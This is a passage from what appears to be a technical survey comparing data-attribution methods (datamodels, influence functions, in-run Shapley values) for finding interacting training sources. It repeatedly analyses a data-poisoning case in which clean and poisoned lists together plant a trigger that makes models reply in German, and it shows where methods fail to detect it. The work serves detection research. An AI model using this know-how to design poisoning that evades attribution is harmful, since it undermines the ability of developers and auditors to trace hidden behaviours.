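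This shortcut allows for interactions because it fits the regression separately for each combination. Clarke and colleagues' ridge account is also a linear regression, and it produces a strong interaction between poisoned and clean data. However, the shortcut assumes that training stays close to the starting model. That is plausible for light fine-tuning, but not for pretraining from random parameters, where the network has to build the internal features that the gradients are supposed to describe.

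The evidence for the approximation is weaker than the low error figures make it seem. Zhang and colleagues report average errors of 0.4% to 2.4% of the model's output. But if training changes an output by only 2%, a method that predicts no change also has an error of 2%. A stricter test would compare the error with the change that training caused. The checks on language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters used examples placed in a prompt, so the parameters did not change. These checks therefore provide little evidence about whether fine-tuning models of that size stays within the approximation's range.

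There is also a mathematical guarantee, but it concerns the training loss, the model's average error on its training data. Two models with almost the same training loss can behave differently on other prompts, as Clarke and colleagues' student models did. An investigator who uses the shortcut should therefore actually train models on some of the combinations, including those with the largest predicted interactions.

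### Tensor datamodels

Heidari and colleagues allow interactions among any number of sources but assume that they follow a few simple patterns. In the simplest pattern, each source multiplies the score by one number if it is included and by another if it is not. A sum of R such products has the form

v(S) = Σᵣ Πⱼ (αᵣⱼ + βᵣⱼzⱼ),

where zⱼ is 1 if source j is included and 0 otherwise. The *rank* of v is the smallest number of products that reproduces it exactly. A model of rank R has 2dR numbers to fit, so for 24 sources and rank four there are 192.

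Rank and interaction degree measure different things. A behaviour that needs ten sources at once has an interaction degree of ten but a rank of one, because it can be described by a single product with one factor per source, equal to 1 if the source is present and 0 if it is absent. A test with ten questions, each needing a different pair out of 20 sources, has degree two and rank ten.

Heidari and colleagues prove this for any score that adds up points for questions, where a model answers a question correctly exactly when it has trained on every source in a certain set. The degree is the size of the largest required set. The rank is at most the number of different sets, and equals it if the sets don't overlap. Harder questions, which each need more sources, therefore raise the degree without raising this limit on the rank.

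Redundancy also raises the degree, and the rank doubles for each requirement that several sources can meet. The pump maker's four datasets include two copies of each list, so the degree and rank are both four.

A *tensor train* is another low-rank form. It processes the sources in a fixed order, carrying forward a few numbers that summarise the sources so far. If the two product-to-plant lists come first and the two plant-to-town lists follow, two numbers are enough at every step. If the two kinds of list alternate, four numbers are needed halfway through, because they must summarise both kinds. An investigator may not know in advance which order needs fewer numbers.

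### A test with 24 groups of data

To test these models, Heidari and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a reasoning task. Each question gives a starting number and three relations to apply in turn, each of which adds a fixed amount. For a given question, three interchangeable groups of data taught one relation, three others taught another, and every model learned the third from background data. The remaining 18 groups were irrelevant to that question but could matter for others. The behaviour score was the log-probability of the correct final answer.

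The experimenters included each group with probability 1/2 and trained on up to 1,024 combinations, about 0.006% of those possible. The first two columns of numbers give the share of the variation in the score that each model failed to predict on new combinations. The last gives the error in predicting the effect of removing all three groups that teach a relation from the full mixture, in log-probability units. (Each model also included a correction for the number of groups in the mixture.)

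| Datamodel | Unexplained, 512 runs | Unexplained, 1,024 runs | Joint-removal error, 1,024 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| With pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| With pairs and triples | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Radial-basis kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

Both tensor models predicted better from 512 runs than any of the other models did from 1,024. The linear model hardly improved with more runs, so its form limited its accuracy.

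For the models with pairs and triples, the larger problem was too little data. The ideal outcome function has an interaction degree of six. If the score were 1 when both relations are covered and 0 otherwise, the best additive fit would leave 60% of the variation unexplained. Adding pairs would reduce that to 19%, and adding triples to 3%. The model with triples could therefore have done almost as well as the tensor models on average if it hadn't had 2,325 coefficients to estimate. High-order interactions matter more near the full mixture, where three copies have to be removed together before the score changes. The model with triples predicted those removals worse than the linear model did.

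These results come from a task built to have the structure that tensor models assume. Low rank alone did not guarantee a good fit, since a third tensor form, which arranges the sources in a tree, left 77% of the variation unexplained, more than the linear model did.

### Results with less artificial data

Heidari and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open language model, on documents about sports and music. For each of five pairings of a sport with a kind of music, one optional group held four documents about the sport and another held four about the music. They did 96 fine-tuning runs on 88 different combinations of groups. On held-out combinations, the linear model explained 57.9% of the variation (R²), a model with pairwise terms explained 56.5%, and a sum of five products explained 66.8%.

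This is the best evidence that the method helps with a real language model, but the gain is uncertain. The standard deviations across 15 ways of splitting the same runs were 4.8 points for the linear model and 8.4 for the product model. Keeping the best of eight fits of the product model gave an R² of only 0.616. Averaging several fits of different rank raised it to 0.734, which suggests that single fits are unstable with so few runs.

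On AG News, a collection of news articles sorted into four subjects, the differences were much smaller. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on every combination of eight groups of articles. They fitted each datamodel to 128 of the 256 results and compared its estimates of the groups' Shapley values with the exact ones. The median relative error was 0.356 for the linear model and 0.329 for the tensor train. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values directly, had an error of 0.123.

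This comparison can't show that interactions are weak in ordinary text classification, because Shapley values don't reveal interactions. For the Banzhaf value, where the errors were 0.170 and 0.163, a linear model could estimate it exactly even if interactions were strong, because the model's ideal coefficients at p = 1/2 are the Banzhaf values.

Another experiment on AG News did compare predictions of the whole outcome, using a simple word-count classifier and ten groups made by splitting each subject at random into two or three parts. When fitted to half the combinations, the linear model left 48% of the variation unexplained, while a sum of products left 1.4%. This is probably because parts of the same subject can replace one another, so the classifier fails badly only when a whole subject is missing. The strength of an interaction therefore depends on how the investigator divides the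 data as well as on what the data contain.

Interactions between data sources also change during training. Heidari and colleagues followed models learning multi-step arithmetic from eight groups of examples, using all 256 combinations of the groups and three seeds. Interactions accounted for up to about 66% of the variation in the score during training, but only 22% at the end. Two halves of the hardest group were complementary while the models were beginning to master those problems, and redundant once the models had mastered them. One explanation is that each half alone was too little data to learn from at first, but nearly enough later.

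Strong interactions therefore seem easy to produce when each group supplies something the model needs, or when several groups supply the same thing. We can't tell from these experiments how often they occur in real training mixtures, because the experimenters chose most of the groups with interactions in mind.

### Sparse interactions among single examples

Even low-rank models become hard to fit when the units are thousands of individual examples. An alternative is to assume that only a few interactions matter. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that important interactions are *hierarchical*, meaning that smaller groups within an important combination usually matter too. It fits *gradient-boosted trees*, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, and then converts the trees into a list of interaction terms.

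A tree splits the runs by whether they include the unit that makes the most difference, then repeats this within each half. This works well for complementary sources when each run includes about half the data, because each source has an effect on average. It would also find source C from the earlier example, whose opposite effects cancel, because C makes a clear difference once the tree has split on A. The hard case is a behaviour that appears with either of two sources but not with both. Neither source has an average effect, so neither stands out as the first split. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do poorly when interactions aren't hierarchical.

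Most of the experiments concern words in an input or parts of a network, but one concerns training data. It reuses 300,000 training runs from *Datamodels*, each on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which form about 1.25 billion pairs. For 60 test images, Butler and colleagues looked for the pairs and triples of training images with the strongest interactions. The redundant pairs they display are often near-duplicates, which is reassuring. The complementary pairs are harder to judge, and one is a redundant pair of bird images that the selection rule included by mistake.

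The experiment included no retraining to check whether the listed interactions were real. It also had few samples by the method's own standards. Butler and colleagues measured accuracy on words and image patches with at least 2·n·log₂(n) samples for n units. For 50,000 images, 300,000 runs is less than a fifth of that number. The experiment shows that the search is possible at this size, but not how many of its findings are correct.

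*STRIDE* (2026) also relies on sparsity to measure fewer subsets. However, its model adds up influence scores for individual examples, so it can find a few important examples but has no terms for their interactions.

*GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) limits the number of unknowns in a different way, by inferring interactions from features of the training examples. It computes a short list of features for each example from a model's internal activity and prediction errors. Its formula adds up the relevance scores of the chosen examples, then applies a penalty based on the squared length of the sum of their features. Examples with similar features count as redundant and those with opposing features as complementary, so the method doesn't need to estimate a coefficient for each pair.

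They tested the formula by retraining a 50-million-parameter model on subsets of web text and measuring its loss on five sets of questions. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.361, compared with 0.174 for the best of three additive methods. The relevance scores were also new, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the pair terms.

The assumption could be badly wrong when tracing a hidden behaviour. Clarke and colleagues' clean and poisoned lists were complementary, but Min and colleagues' formula would probably class them as redundant because they were very similar.

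### Regressions on mixture proportions

Developers who are planning a training run usually care less about whether to include a source than about how much of it to use. Some fit curves that predict loss from each source's share of the training tokens. An early example is Data Mixing Laws, which Ye and colleagues proposed in 2024. For each domain i of test text, it predicts

loss = cᵢ + kᵢ·exp(Σ tᵢⱼrⱼ),

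where rⱼ is the share of source j and the other letters are constants to fit. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes how developers fit this law to small models and short runs to predict the loss of larger ones. It also covers BiMix, which predicts the loss on each domain from that domain's own share and the length of training. RegMix, also from 2024, fits a general regression to many small runs, so whether it can capture interactions depends on the type of regression.

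Neither BiMix nor Data Mixing Laws has terms for interactions between sources. BiMix leaves out other sources' shares, and Data Mixing Laws adds the sources' effects together inside the exponential. With two sources, the predicted loss on a domain can only rise or only fall as one source's share grows. Such a curve couldn't describe the German-reply rate, which was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned and peaked in between.

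A later paper, *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, fits "synergy" coefficients, but its first-order coefficients measure how much one domain speeds up learning of one target task, an effect of a single source. To test the scaling law, the experimenters trained models with 30 and 150 million parameters on the mixtures predicted to be best and worst for each of three tasks. The predicted best mixture outperformed the predicted worst every time. This supports the law's overall direction, but a law without interaction terms might have passed the same test.

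*DomainPilot* (2026) outlines a regression with an interaction term for each pair of domains, but leaves the experiments needed to fit it to future work. Those experiments would vary each domain's share by up to 20%, a range so narrow that interactions could be hard to detect. For example, if a score equals 72 times the fraction of domain A included times the fraction of domain B included, removing 20% of each gives an interaction of only 2.9 points.

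Another problem with shares is that they have to add up to one, so diminishing returns from each source can look like an interaction between them. Suppose a score equals 10√a + 10√b, where a and b are the billions of tokens from two sources. There is no interaction, since the effect of each source doesn't depend on the amount of the other. But if the total is fixed, the score is highest for an equal split, as it might be if the sources were complementary. To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator has to vary the total amount of data as well as the shares.

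These laws mostly predict loss, and a behaviour can change a lot while average loss hardly moves. For example, a model that answers in German only when a prompt mentions Michael would look normal on almost any test text. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that even for ordinary abilities, it isn't obvious how predicted loss on a domain translates into performance on a task. An investigator could fit a similar curve directly to a behaviour score, but would need a formula that allows thresholds and peaks.

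### Prediction, identification and selection

An investigator may want to predict the score of an untried mixture, identify which sources interact, or choose a good set of data. A fitted model can do one of these well and another badly. Heidari and colleagues' experiment with 12 groups of data illustrates this. Each question required three relations, and the model could learn each relation from either of two groups, so eight of the 220 possible triples of groups covered all three relations. The researchers fitted all the datamodels to the same 177 training runs.

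| Datamodel | Rank correlation with the actual scores of triples | Precision in finding complete triples | Complete sets among recommended mixtures of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.03 | 0.06 | 63% |
| With pairs | 0.01 | 0.05 | 95% |
| With pairs and triples | 0.04 | 0.32 | 100% |
| Radial-basis kernel | 0.05 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Sum of products | 0.04 | 0.31 | 88% |
| Tensor train | 0.16 | 0.76 | 98% |

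Each model ranked all 220 triples by the size of their predicted three-way interaction, and the middle column shows how close the complete triples came to the top. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.05. The kernel model's ranking was barely better than random, yet every mixture it recommended was complete. Recommending a good mixture is easier because it only requires finding a few combinations that work, without identifying why they work.

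The tensor train led in finding triples, but it was set up using knowledge that a real investigator wouldn't have. The experimenters knew which groups taught which relation, and they used this to propose some of the orders for the tensor train, then chose among the orders using the validation data. The sum of products, which doesn't depend on the order, found the triples no better than the ordinary regression with triples. The tensor train was also behind the ordinary regression with 48 or 64 new runs, and overtook it only at 96.

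In the 24-group experiment, the model that predicted more accurately did not choose better mixtures. After 1,024 runs, the tensor train left 7% of the variation unexplained, compared with 26% for the kernel model. But when each model recommended a mixture of three groups for each of ten tasks, all ten of the kernel model's choices were complete, compared with eight of the tensor train's. The prediction test used random mixtures of about 12 groups, and mixtures of three are so rare among them that the models had to extrapolate to recommend them. In the Qwen2-7B experiment, the model with pairs predicted slightly worse than the linear model, but it found four of the five sport–music pairs expected to interact most, as many as the sum of products found.

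Reducing a fitted model to one score per source can also discard useful information. In an eight-group version of the reasoning task, the kernel model's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual scores. When Heidari and colleagues instead added up Shapley values calculated from the same model, the correlation fell to 0.39. Zhang and colleagues also reduce their model to one score per item when they select data, rating each item by the average predicted score of the mixtures that contain it.

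An investigator looking for interacting sources should use the fitted model to predict the scores of combinations directly, then retrain to confirm any interaction that appears.

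## Influence functions and in-training Shapley values for groups of data

Fitted formulas need dozens or thousands of training runs, whereas an influence function needs only one trained model.

### From one example to a group

Suppose a model's parameters θ minimise the average loss on N training examples, and an investigator wants to know how removing a group S of those examples would change some output f. The output has to be a smooth function of θ, so the investigator could use the log-probability of a German first word but not the percentage of replies in German.

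The first step is to give every example in the group some extra weight ε in the training loss:

(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(θ) + ε Σ ℓⱼ(θ),

where the first sum runs over all N examples and the second over the group. With ε = 0 this is the original loss. With ε = −1/N the group's loss cancels out, which amounts to removing the group.

Next comes the shift in the parameters. At the minimum, the gradient of the total loss is zero for every value of ε. Write gⱼ for the gradient of example j's loss and H for the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the average training loss. A small extra weight adds ε Σ gⱼ to the gradient, and moving the parameters by δ adds about Hδ. The two must cancel, so δ = −ε H⁻¹ Σ gⱼ. Setting ε to −1/N gives

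δ ≈ (1/N) Σ uⱼ, where uⱼ = H⁻¹gⱼ.

The last step converts the parameter shift into a change in the output, using the gradient of f:

change in f ≈ ∇f·δ = (1/N) Σ ∇f·uⱼ.

Both approximations are linear, so a group's score is the sum of its members' scores, and the interaction term for any two groups is always exactly zero. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this zero comes from the approximation, not from retraining itself. Real retraining can produce an interaction in two ways. Removing source A changes the curvature H, so removing B then moves the parameters by a different amount. The output also need not change in proportion to the size of the parameter shift.

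The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. Neural networks rarely satisfy either condition, so practical versions approximate H, for example with EK-FAC, and add a small constant to keep the inverse stable.

### Summed scores and real removals

Koh and colleagues used such sums in 2019 to estimate the effects of removing groups. Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, objected that removing a large group can move the parameters too far for a linear estimate, so they included the second-order term in the parameter shift. That term grows roughly with the square of the share of data removed, so it is negligible for one example but not for half the training set. It also depends on how much the group's average curvature differs from that of the full set.

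They tested the correction with logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When they removed half the training data, the correction raised the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results by more than 55%. For deep networks, neither the sum nor the corrected version gave good estimates.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Most Influential Subset Selection* how wrong sums of individual influences can be, even in ordinary linear regression, where exact formulas exist. They study how to find the k examples whose joint removal changes a prediction most. The usual approach scores each example once and picks the k with the highest scores.

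One reason this fails is *leverage*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the model's prediction for a training example depends on that example's own label. Suppose the training set contains c copies of an example with leverage h. Hu and colleagues' formulas imply that the real effect of removing all the copies is 1/(1 − ch) times the sum of their influence scores. A second-order correction to the parameter shift multiplies the sum by only 1 + ch.

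| Combined leverage of the copies, ch | Real effect ÷ summed scores | Second-order estimate ÷ summed scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.0 |

A combined leverage near 1 means that the rest of the data contain almost no evidence on the point in question. This is the case when a behaviour disappears without one source. The second-order correction can then at most double the first-order estimate, which may be a hundred times too small.

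Hu and colleagues call this *amplification*. They also describe *cancellation*, in which removing two high-scoring examples changes the prediction less than removing one of them. Both problems remain even when each example's score exactly matches its individual effect.

An *adaptive* search removes the highest-scoring example, refits the model, scores the remaining examples again and repeats. It beat the one-pass method at every group size that Hu and colleagues tried, in linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network. It can still fail when the best group is a cluster of near-copies, because an example outside the cluster may have the largest individual effect and the search can't undo its first choice.

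The same idea could help show that an effect is joint. An investigator could remove source A, retrain, and score the other sources again. If B's score falls from 72 to zero, B mattered only when A was present. If it rises from zero to 72, A had made B redundant. Ten sources would require ten retrained models instead of one for every pair, although each new score is still only a linear estimate.

Hu and colleagues also question a popular benchmark, the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between summed scores and actual results on random subsets of the data. A method could do well on this benchmark because its scores suit an additive formula, but still poorly predict the effect of removing a particular group.

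### A pair term from the curvature of the output

Heo and colleagues keep the linear estimate of the parameter shift but expand the output to second order:

change in f ≈ ∇f·δ + ½ δᵀH_f δ,

where H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of f. Since δ is a sum over the examples in the group, the last term splits into pairs. Two different examples a and b contribute

(1/N²) × u_aᵀH_f u_b.

The correction also includes a term for each example on its own, so only part of the correction is an interaction in the sense used here. The remaining error is roughly proportional to the cube of the parameter shift.

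In Heo and colleagues' experiments, f is a loss, so lower is better, and a positive pair term means that the two examples push the model in similar directions. Suppose two similar examples have influence scores of 3 each and a pair term of 2. If we ignore each example's own second-order term, removing both raises the loss by 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, more than the sum of their scores. Adding a second copy of both changes the loss by −3 − 3 + 2 = −4, so the extra copies help less than the sum predicts. Only the linear part changes sign between removal and addition, because the pair term contains two shifts whose sign changes cancel.

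When f is the loss, a negative pair term means that the examples are complementary for lowering it. If f is instead a score that rises with the behaviour, a positive term means they are complementary. The scale of f also matters, because switching from a probability to its log-odds changes H_f.

Logistic regression with two classes shows where the sign comes from. The pair term is then proportional to

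(σ_a − y_a)(σ_b − y_b) × x_aᵀM x_b,

where y is the label (0 or 1), σ is the model's predicted probability of a 1, x is the input and M combines the two curvature matrices. The last factor measures how similar the inputs are. The first two are prediction errors, which are positive for examples labelled 0 and negative for examples labelled 1. Similar inputs with the same label therefore count as redundant, and similar inputs with different labels count as complementary, because together they mark out the boundary between the classes.

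This is encouraging for cases like the German-reply experiment, where the clean and poisoned number lists were similar inputs with different responses. The formula would tend to class such pairs as complementary.

#### Tests against retraining

Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with retraining for six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on MNIST to a small image network on CIFAR-10. For each combination, they formed 50 groups and retrained without each group in turn. Adding the second-order term improved the rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss in all six settings, by up to 0.67. Basu and colleagues' correction gave unstable results, and combining the two corrections either made little difference or made the results much worse.

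Each group consisted of one training example and its nearest neighbours according to the model's outputs, rather than a whole source. The groups usually had 400 examples, less than 1% of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Redundancy is strongest in groups like these. The experiment shows that the correction improves estimates for clusters of similar examples, but not that it can find two dissimilar sources that produce a behaviour only in combination.

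The estimate would be simple to extend to whole sources. Summing the vectors u over all the examples in source A gives U_A, and the estimated interaction between sources A and B is (1/N²) × U_AᵀH_f U_B. With ten sources, an investigator could estimate all 45 pairwise interactions without any more training. Heo and colleagues didn't try this, and removing a whole source may move the parameters too far for the estimate to be accurate.

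#### Choosing data for Llama-3.1-8B

In the largest experiment, Heo and colleagues used the pair terms to choose training data. For each of seven tests, they selected 13,534 of about 270,000 examples of instructions and answers and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them, with five seeds. They selected the examples one at a time, and the pair terms lowered the ranking of candidates that overlapped with those already chosen.

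| Selection method | GSM8K (maths problems) | SQuAD (reading) | Average of seven tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 46.75 | 75.76 | 63.00 |
| Additive influence | 19.35 | 76.92 | 57.31 |
| Influence with pair terms | 52.69 | 79.87 | 66.85 |

Choosing the examples with the highest additive scores did worse than choosing at random. In a smaller experiment with image classifiers, the additive method had picked examples from only a few classes, and something similar may have happened here. Adding the pair terms made the selection better than random, and gave the best result of all the methods on five of the seven tests. On GSM8K, two methods that just pick text similar to the test questions did better, scoring about 58.

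The experiment supports using pair terms to avoid redundant data. It provides little evidence about complementary data, because a method that only spread its choices more widely might have gained as much.

#### Interactions that the pair term misses

The pair term depends on the curvature of the output, so it is zero whenever the output is a linear function of the parameters. It is therefore zero in all of Hu and colleagues' linear-regression examples of amplification and cancellation, where the output is a single prediction. The interactions in those examples come entirely from the parameter shift, which Heo and colleagues treat as linear. Basu and colleagues' correction applies to the parameter shift, but it was unreliable for neural networks.

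Hu and colleagues mention two outputs, the training loss and the size of the parameter change, whose gradient is zero at the trained model. This makes every additive score zero, but the pair terms can still be nonzero.

### GRASP's redundancy penalty

GRASP, the method of Min and colleagues that infers interactions from features of the training examples, starts from a similar expansion but gives up more of its detail. It follows from a bound on how much a single update can improve the target:

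improvement ≥ η Σ g_f·uᵢ − (βη²/2) × |Σ uᵢ|².

Here η is the step size, g_f is the gradient of the target loss, uᵢ is the update direction from example i, and β is an upper limit on the curvature of the target loss. Expanding the square gives a penalty of βη² × uᵢ·uⱼ for each pair, which is positive for redundant examples and negative for complementary ones.

The bound replaces the actual curvature H_f in Heo and colleagues' formula with the same worst-case value in every direction. It can therefore penalise two examples for being similar in a way that doesn't affect the target. The bound also covers only one update, so for a full retraining Min and colleagues have to add a term for the difference between that update and the actual training path.

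A second simplification could reverse the sign of an interaction. The exact calculation finds the similarity of two update directions by multiplying the similarity of the model's internal activity on the two examples by the similarity of its prediction errors. To save memory, GRASP adds the two similarities instead. Suppose two examples produce very similar internal activity (similarity 1) and partly opposing errors (−0.5). The product is −0.5, which marks the pair as complementary, but GRASP's sum is +0.5, which marks it as redundant. Clean and poisoned lists could easily be such a pair.

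These shortcuts seem to do little harm in ordinary data selection. In the retraining tests on web text, GRASP's average rank correlation was about twice that of the best additive method. GRASP was ahead on all five sets of questions, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.46, and its correlation was positive for 92% of the items tested, compared with 65% for the best additive method. Min and colleagues also retrained on 30 of the subsets with three seeds each. GRASP's correlation was 0.41 ± 0.05 and the best competing method's was 0.24, so seed noise is unlikely to explain the lead. But all the subsets came from one web corpus, and no test involved sources of different kinds.

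*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* scores a whole subset of training data by how much more uncertain the model's answer would be without it. The score can detect near-duplicates, but it depends on the inputs and the model's gradients, not on the training labels, so it can't distinguish two examples with the same input and opposite labels. This makes it unsuitable for finding contrasts between sources.

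### Adding up contributions during one training run

Influence functions are computed from the finished model, whereas *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) measures each example's contribution during training. At each step, *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) adds up the gradients of a small batch of examples and moves the parameters by −η times the total, where η is the learning rate. The paper's method, In-Run Data Shapley, treats each step as a separate game in which the players are the examples in the batch and the payoff is the change in a test loss. An example's final score is the sum of its Shapley values over all the steps.

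No retraining is necessary, because one step changes the loss so little that a short expansion describes it well. To second order, the Shapley value of example z at one step is

−η ∇f·g_z + (η²/2) × g_zᵀH_f Σ gⱼ,

where the sum runs over the whole batch. The first term is the direct effect of z on the test loss f. The second contains half of the joint effect of z with each other member of the batch, since the Shapley value splits a pair's joint effect equally. (It also contains a term for z alone.) When Wang and colleagues tested the expansion on GPT-2, a small language model, the error in the change at a single step was under 10% with the first term and under 4% with both.

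#### Why the total does not predict a removal

Wang and colleagues describe the sum of the steps as the loss change that would occur if training used only a subset of the data. But each step starts from the parameters the full run had reached, which all the earlier data helped produce, including the data supposedly left out. Retraining without source A would reach different parameters, so source B's examples would have different effects.

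A simple case shows how much this matters. Let a and b be the fractions of sources A and B that the model has trained on so far. Let the behaviour score be 72ab for a complementary pair and 72 × (1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)) for a redundant pair. If the steps are small, adding up the contributions gives these results.

| Order of training | Complementary, credit to A | Complementary, credit to B | Redundant, credit to A | Redundant, credit to B |
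| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of A, then all of B | 0 | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| Evenly mixed | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| All of B, then all of A | 72 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Real loss if left out | 72 | 72 | 0 | 0 |

When training mixes the sources evenly, each source in both pairs gets 36, the same as its ordinary Shapley value, so the totals again can't distinguish the two cases. When one source comes first, the source that completes a complementary pair gets all the credit, so a fine-tuning dataset could get all the credit for a behaviour that also depends on the pretraining data.

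The second-order term doesn't solve this, because it covers only pairs in the same batch. Suppose training takes 1,000 steps, each with a thousandth of each source. For the complementary pair, whose interaction is 72 points, the same-batch joint effects then add up to 72/1,000, or about 0.07 points. Nearly all of the interaction is included in the first-order terms, because each gradient depends on what the model has already learned.

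Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In one test, they searched about 320,000 texts for the training text behind a passage on a similar topic. The right text ranked 145.6 on average with the first-order score and 141.6 with the second-order score. In another test, they removed texts with negative scores and retrained. This cut the number of steps needed to reach a given loss by around 25% with either score.

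The timing of the contributions may be more informative than their total. In the evenly mixed case, A's contribution per step rises during training if the sources are complementary and falls if they are redundant. A falling contribution could also reflect ordinary diminishing returns, so this would be a hint at best. Wang and colleagues followed whole domains of the Pile dataset through a training run, using a mathematical text as the test. General web pages contributed positively at first, then negatively, and then hardly at all, while arXiv papers dominated. They suggest that general text helps a model learn basic language early on. If so, some of the credit that arXiv papers received later may depend on the earlier web pages.

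#### The version for Adam

Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update using running averages of earlier gradients, so an update is no longer a simple sum over the batch. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang et al., 2026) restores the sum by treating the running averages from earlier steps as fixed and approximating the rescaling as linear. The resulting scores are first-order and additive, with no term for interactions between pairs.

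The scores depend on the choice of optimiser. Scores from separate SGD and Adam runs had a correlation of only about 0.11. Within a single Adam run, scores calculated as if the optimiser were SGD had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured changes after one update, and scores calculated for Adam had a correlation of more than 0.99. These correlations don't show how well the scores predict the effects of leaving data out of training.

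Treating the running averages as fixed also ignores one way in which sources can interact. If source A produces large gradients, Adam takes smaller steps in those directions for a while, which reduces the effect of source B. The optimiser can even determine whether a joint behaviour appears, as it did for the Gemma students in the German-reply experiment.

#### The order of the data

An influence function gives two identical training examples the same score even if one came at the start of training and the other at the end. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, define a removal that takes the order into account. They leave an example out of one particular step, keep all the later batches the same, and ask how the final model would differ. To avoid rerunning the training, they estimate the answer as

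η ∇f·P g_z,

where g_z is the example's gradient at that step, ∇f is the gradient of the test loss at the final model, and P is a product with one factor, I − ηₖHₖ, for each later step k. Each factor describes how that step shrinks or otherwise changes the difference that the missing example made.

Under a common approximation to the curvature, the formula implies that an early example loses influence whenever a later example has a similar gradient. For example, if training includes one text on quantum computing early on and many more later, the first text hardly affects the final model, but its influence lasts if no others follow. The calculation therefore shows which later data made an earlier example redundant, which an ordinary influence score can't do.

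It also avoids In-Run Data Shapley's problem with the order of complementary sources. If all of A comes before all of B and the score is 72ab, the estimated effect of removing A includes the effect on later steps, so both sources get the full 72.

For a model with 410 million parameters, data had a strong influence during a very short period at the start of training, little for a long time after that, and more again towards the end. An investigator who compares two sources should therefore check when each entered training. But the estimate is still linear in the weight of the removed example. To estimate the effect of removing a whole source, the investigator would have to add up the estimates for many single removals, each of which assumes that the rest of the source stays in place.

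### Behaviours that vanish when a source is removed

Whether an expansion around the fully trained model can describe a behaviour that disappears without one of the sources depends on how the behaviour fades as that source's weight falls from 1 to 0. The table compares the simple complementary and redundant pairs with Clarke and colleagues' ridge account of the German replies, using the same constants as before (5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples). For the ridge account, A is the clean data and the score is 100 times the trigger's share. Both estimates use exact derivatives with respect to the two sources' weights, so they are better than any practical method could provide.

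| Case | Real drop without A | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate | Real interaction | Second-order interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complementary, 72ab | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Redundant, 72(1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −72 | −72 |
| Ridge account | 73 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 73 | 0.4 |

In the first case the expansion works perfectly because the behaviour weakens steadily as either source loses weight, so the effect of a tiny change in weight shows what removing the source completely would do. The first-order scores identify both sources, but they would be the same if each source contributed 72 points independently, so the pair term is needed to show that the effect is joint.

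The redundant pair gets first-order scores of zero, so screening by those scores would miss it. The pair term detects it, which is a good reason to calculate the term for every pair of sources, not only those that stand out.

The ridge account is the discouraging case, because the behaviour collapses only when almost all the clean examples are gone. A second-order expansion therefore estimates a drop of 1.7 points instead of 73 and misses nearly all of the interaction. Adding terms would help very slowly, since it would take 58 to estimate half of the real drop.

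Practical methods would do no better here. The trigger's share is a linear function of the regression's parameters, so Heo and colleagues' pair term would be exactly zero. A score that is nonlinear in the share would give a non-zero term, but that term would still use a linear estimate of the parameter shift, and this estimate is far too small.

Redundant sources can be just as hard to detect if each contains more than enough material. Suppose the score is 72 × (1 − e^(−10(a + b))), which is almost exactly 72 with either source or both, and zero with neither. The real interaction is −72, but the second-order estimate is about −0.00001.

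Influence scores could reveal the clean data's role if the investigator calculated them for a model trained on only the poisoned lists, asking what adding one more example of each kind would do. Under the ridge account, a clean example would then score 10,000 times as high as a poisoned one, which reverses the ranking in the full mixture. The investigator would notice the clean data first, provided the score is sensitive enough to register changes in a model that never answers in German.

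With ten sources, this would take ten models, each trained on one source alone and used to score the other nine. That is feasible for fine-tuning datasets, but not for most pretraining mixtures. The scores would be useful only for choosing which pairs to retrain on, because their size means very little. In this example, adding up the clean examples' scores predicts that the trigger's share will rise by about 61, but a share can't exceed 1.

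## Attribution tests on real language-model training mixtures

Someone who notices an unexpected behaviour in a real model usually doesn't know which sources to test, or whether more than one is responsible. In 2026, Rosser and Lee tried to trace several such behaviours to the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3. They started with the 7-billion-parameter model after *mid-training*, a stage that follows ordinary pretraining and concentrates on maths, code and worked reasoning. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of one of the published fine-tuning datasets.

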